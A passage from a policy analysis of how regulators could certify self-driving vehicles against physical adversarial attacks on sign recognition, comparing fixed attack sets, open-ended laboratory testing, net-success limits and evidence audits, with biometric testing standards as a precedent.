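| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | Simulated heavy rain, accuracy above 90% required | 2,031 of 2,580 correct (79%) | Fail |
| The same | Digital attack, accuracy above 90% required | 552 of 2,580 correct (21%) | Fail |
| Training, test and evaluation data are independent | Inspection of code and documents | Three separate sets | Pass |
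| The model's decisions are explained | Heat maps for 60 pictures of each sign type | The centre of the picture mattered most | Pass |

The requirement on worst-case error doesn't specify a number or an attack, so the auditor chooses both. Alagarswamy and colleagues say that their 90 per cent is only an example. Two auditors could apply the same requirement to the same classifier and reach opposite verdicts, for instance if one chose light rain and the other heavy rain.

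The digital attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the pixels in small steps to increase the model's error while keeping each pixel's total change within a set budget, here 0.3. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, each could change by up to 77 of the usual 255 levels, roughly ten times the limit researchers commonly use for colour pictures. A network without special defences normally gets almost nothing right under such a strong attack, so the remaining 21 per cent accuracy probably reflects other settings, such as a small number of steps. The paper does not give the number of steps. The name and budget are therefore not enough to specify even a digital attack.

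The two passes are weaker evidence than they look. The sign fills most of each picture in this dataset, so a heat map centred on the picture gives little information about which part of the sign the model used. The inspection of the data is more convincing, because putting frames from the same video in both the training and test sets would inflate the accuracy.

The team did not print anything. At the start of the work, BSI had said that "testing standards cannot be developed on paper" (eeNews Europe, *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars*). Alagarswamy and colleagues acknowledge that physical attacks are the larger threat and more important to test against.

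A follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, brought in the testing company TÜVIT and was due to run until September 2024, according to B2B Cyber Security. Von Twickel said it aimed to cover more complex systems, test industry-grade products and produce a technical guideline for vehicle approval. In January 2025, BSI submitted *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025) to the UN working party on automated vehicles. Its title suggests that it covers how to derive and evaluate requirements, which is a different task from listing attacks and limits.

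Researchers have not settled on a standard test either. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle vision, outlines a framework of datasets, metrics and protocols but leaves standardised assessment to future research.

### The argument for a fixed set

The case for certifying vehicles with a fixed set of published attacks depends on four premises:

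1. The attack artefacts give the same result in any competent laboratory.
2. A vehicle's results on them predict its results on other attacks.
3. A threshold separates acceptable from unacceptable risk.
4. Manufacturers cannot pass just by training on the set.

If any of these is false, a pass does not show that the vehicle is acceptably safe from physical attacks, though a fail may still be useful.

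### Would laboratories agree?

Laboratories could standardise attack prints, as is done with the dummies in braking tests, for example by buying them from one supplier. The car trials by Wang and colleagues are also encouraging because all three drives in each combination gave the same result. If a given print almost always or almost never fools a given car, small differences in light and position will seldom change the test result.

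Those drives took place at one site in similar light, so they are evidence only of repeatability. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which several laboratories tested the same prints on the same vehicle. The large losses in effectiveness when attacks moved outdoors or to another camera suggest that the laboratories' results would differ substantially, at least for prints that are neither very strong nor very weak.

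A supporter can fairly reply that shared prints, agreed lighting and an interlaboratory trial would fix most of this, and of the four premises, this one is the most likely to become true. Until somebody runs the trial, a manufacturer whose vehicle failed narrowly could reasonably dispute the result.

### Do results predict other attacks?

Some defences work regardless of the attack's pattern. In the simulation in *SoK*, stickers hid stop signs effectively at close range, but the driving system had already detected the sign from further away, kept it in its tracker and still decided to stop. Any other sticker that worked only at close range would fail against this system for the same reason, so testing a few such stickers could predict the results of many.

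The prediction does not extend to other kinds of attack. Sign memory protects a car against hiding attacks but makes fake signs more effective, so a car that has it could score best on a set of hiding attacks and worst on a set of fake signs. Even among hiding attacks, one car in the trials by Wang and colleagues passed or failed depending on the choice of stand-in model.

Prediction is even harder because researchers publish the attacks that worked on the models they had, and some, like Morgulis and colleagues, screen their signs first. Wang and colleagues tested every earlier method shown to transfer to unseen models in the physical world, and three of their four cars resisted all of them. A certification test using the same attacks would have given these three cars identical scores, without showing which was most vulnerable to a new attack.

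A vehicle's failure against a published attack is still informative. If a well-known sticker makes a car miss a stop sign, anyone with the file and a printer may be able to repeat the attack. This justifies rejecting vehicles that fail against published attacks, but not approving those that resist them.

A regulator could check whether results on the fixed set of published attacks predict resistance to new ones. It would test ten vehicles with the fixed set, then with new attacks that the manufacturers had not seen, and compare the two rankings. With ten vehicles, the rank correlation would have to be at least about 0.65 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. If most vehicles scored zero on the fixed set, they would be tied, and the comparison would not be meaningful.

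### Where should the limit be?

Regulators often set limits when they cannot calculate the exact risk. A braking rule specifies speeds and targets even though real crashes vary, and it still excludes the worst products. The 90 per cent figure in the BSI and ZF project would serve the same purpose if experts could justify it.

An attack's success rate is only one part of the risk. Suppose 300 cars of one model pass a stickered stop sign every day, and the attack succeeds on 5 per cent of drives. About 15 cars a day would miss the sign. On a quiet road with 10 such cars a day, one would miss it about every two days. The harm also depends on whether the car only displays the sign or drives itself, and on how long the sticker stays on the sign.

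Unlike rain, attackers can also choose their method. If one of ten attacks always works and the other nine never do, the average success rate is 10 per cent, but an attacker who learns this will use the one that works. A limit on the average would therefore be misleading. A limit on attack success in single frames would be misleading too, because it could reject the simulated vehicle in *SoK* that kept stopping even when its detector missed the sign.

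*Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021), a study of traffic-sign recognition, points out that some attacks take much more effort than others, so some are unrealistic for a given attacker. A regulator could therefore set stricter limits for attacks that need only a printer than for those that need access to the vehicle's software.

The human-driver benchmark in the new UN rules offers another way to choose a limit. Most people can read a stop sign with a few stickers on it, which suggests a limit close to zero for such stickers. A poster that looks like a different sign would also deceive people, so a vehicle's failure there is more excusable. The benchmark helps justify a limit, but verifying one close to zero takes hundreds of drives. Society still has to decide how much remaining risk to accept, because laboratory measurements can't determine that.

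### Can manufacturers train on the test?

Training on known attacks is partly what a regulator wants. If manufacturers add altered signs to their training images, the cars may also resist similar alterations that nobody has published. Crash tests work this way. Manufacturers know the test in advance and still build stronger cars.

A crash barrier applies the same physical forces to every car, but a network can learn to recognise a printed test pattern. A manufacturer could add thousands of correctly labelled photographs of the exact test prints to the training data and still leave the car vulnerable to other patterns. The rain test in the BSI and ZF project has the same weakness. The team simulated rain with a public software filter and had trained the classifier without any altered pictures. Training with that filter would probably raise the score, whether or not the classifier improved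 in real rain.

Manufacturers could also cheat deliberately. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and clean their exhaust only during it. A fixed set of printed signs would be at least as easy to detect.

The usual remedy is to keep some tests secret. This works poorly for cameras because each test exposes the printed pattern to the car's camera. If the car stores its images or sends them to the manufacturer, the pattern is no longer secret after one drive.

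Alternatively, the laboratory could publish the recipe and compute new patterns for every test. This makes memorising a print useless, but results become less reproducible between laboratories because patterns from one recipe vary in strength. If they varied as much as the simulated objects of Athalye and colleagues (a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points), the average over 20 patterns would have a standard error of about 4.9 points, and reducing it to 2 points would take about 118 patterns.

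A laboratory could test a car with both the public print and new prints made by the same method, then compare the results. If the public print fools the car on 2 per cent of drives, but new prints that are about as strong against the reference model fool it on 30 per cent, the car's software has probably been tuned to resist the public print in particular. This check does not detect a defence that works against all prints made by that method but fails against prints made by a different one.

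### Biometric testing as a precedent

Makers of fingerprint and face readers have a similar problem, because attackers show the sensor a printed face or a silicone finger. ISO/IEC 30107-3 specifies how to test a reader's ability to detect such fakes. It groups them into species according to how the attacker makes them, for example paper photographs or moulded masks. For each species, the laboratory calculates the attack presentation classification error rate:

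APCER = 1 − (1/N) · Σ (over i = 1 … N) RES_i

where N is the number of times the laboratory presents a fake of that species, and RES_i is 1 if the reader identifies presentation i as an attack and 0 if it does not. The result is the share of fakes that the reader takes for genuine.

The laboratory reports each species separately and takes the highest rate as the measure of the reader's resistance to attacks of a given difficulty. If five species have rates of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 27 per cent, the average is only 6 per cent, but an attacker would use the species with the 27 per cent rate. The laboratory also reports how often the reader rejects genuine users, because a reader that rejected everybody would also reject every fake.

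ISO/IEC 30107-3 leaves the pass mark to certification schemes. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes logins without passwords, certifies biometric readers after tests at accredited laboratories. It grades the fakes used in these tests by the time, skill and equipment they need, and counts how often the complete system accepts one as the enrolled user. Its original requirements limited this acceptance rate to 20 per cent for each type of fake. The Alliance can change the limit without changing how laboratories measure the rate.

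Vehicle tests could group attacks by type (stickers, posters, fake signs, projected light), report the result for the worst type, score what the complete vehicle does, and report its performance on clean signs beside the attack results. A standards body could define the measurement while regulators set the limits.

Reporting the worst type makes a vehicle more likely to fail by chance. Suppose a test has 14 attack types, each with a true success rate of 10 per cent, and a limit of 20 per cent on the observed rate. With 30 independent drives per type, the chance that any one type exceeds the limit is about 2.6 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the 14 does is about 31 per cent. Keeping that chance low requires more drives per type as the number of types increases.

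The attacks are less comparable. A silicone finger copies the ridges that every fingerprint reader measures, so the same method can fool many of them. An adversarial pattern exploits the weaknesses of particular models, so "graffiti-style stickers" may work well against one car and have no effect on another. Even for biometrics, ISO/IEC 30107-3 warns that error rates for one set of fakes may not apply to a different set.

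The limits do not carry over to vehicles either. If a phone allows five attempts, a thief whose fake succeeds at the maximum permitted rate of 20 per cent gets in about 67 per cent of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. FIDO could accept such a high figure partly because the thief also needs the phone and a copy of the owner's fingerprint or face, whereas one altered road sign affects every car that passes. A phone can also respond to a doubtful fingerprint by asking for a passcode, but a driverless car has to decide immediately whether to treat a doubtful stop sign as real.

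### Other criteria a regulator could use

A fixed set of published attacks works better as a minimum test, where failing is grounds for rejection and passing only lets the vehicle continue to other tests. To keep the set relevant, the regulator needs a rule for adding attacks. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes four levels for security research, ranging from theory unconnected to any driving system up to a vulnerability exploited in practice. The regulator could add only attacks near the practical end of this scale, and date each version of the set so that people don't compare results from different years as if the test were the same.

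An accredited laboratory could instead run an open-ended attack, in which it receives the vehicle and tries to fool it by any realistic method. This test best represents an attacker who adapts, because the laboratory can study the car's responses and change the pattern. The screening by Morgulis and colleagues shows how productive this approach can be.

The result depends on the laboratory's skill. If two equally skilled laboratories, working independently, each have a 60 per cent chance of finding an existing weakness, there is a 48 per cent chance that only one will find it and they will disagree on whether the vehicle passes. Using three such laboratories reduces the chance that all of them miss the weakness to 6.4 per cent, but triples the cost.

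A successful attack is easier to reproduce than a pass, in which the laboratory finds no working attack, because the laboratory can hand over the print that worked and a second laboratory can confirm it under the same protocol. To make passes more comparable, the rules should fix the laboratory's working days, its access to software, and the number of candidate patterns and prints it tests. Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating security products, similarly rates attacks by the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment they need.

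Software updates complicate this approach. In *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026), the security standards group GlobalPlatform warns that full Common Criteria certification may be difficult for AI systems that keep changing. It recommends a lighter scheme that evaluates a well-defined AI component in a stated configuration. For physical attacks, that configuration would have to include the camera and its image processing.

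A regulator could limit net attack success, which is the attack's success rate minus the rate for a control artefact. Subtracting the control rate removes some differences between laboratories, because dim light or a dirty windscreen affects both rates. It does not account for an attacker who adapts, since the choice of attack stays the same. It can also let a poor vehicle pass. If the attack succeeds on 60 per cent of drives and the control on 55, the net rate is only 5 points, although the car misses most signs with either sticker on them. The regulator would also need to limit the control rate and set a standard control for every type of attack.

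An audit of the manufacturer's evidence fits Regulations No. 155 and No. 185 best. The manufacturer explains which attacks it considered, how it tested them, and how it will respond to new ones. An auditor can also require the manufacturer to keep looking for attacks after approval, which is not possible with any of the one-off tests. BSI is developing an audit method for AI systems in general. According to the security consultancy usd, the draft, called A5, contains technology-neutral basic criteria and follows ISAE 3000, an international auditing standard.

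The main risk is that the manufacturer chooses attacks that its vehicle resists. Auditors may also disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient, and a well-documented process does not prove that the vehicle is robust.

| Criterion | Agreement between laboratories | Attacker who adapts | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set as a minimum | Potentially good with shared prints, but untested | Poor, and worse as the set ages | The vehicle resists these known attacks |
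| Open-ended attack | Good for confirming a finding, poor for passes | Best of the four, within the time allowed | One team found nothing with a stated effort |
| Limit on net success | Probably better than a raw rate, with a standard control | Same as the attacks used | The pattern adds little to the effect of covering the sign |
| Audit of evidence | Depends on the auditor's judgement | Good if the manufacturer keeps testing new attacks | The manufacturer's argument convinced the auditor |

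An authority can make an audit more reproducible by requiring the manufacturer to submit its prints, controls and original frames with the test report. It can then pick some of the claimed results at random, have an independent laboratory repeat them, and add a few attacks that the manufacturer did not choose.
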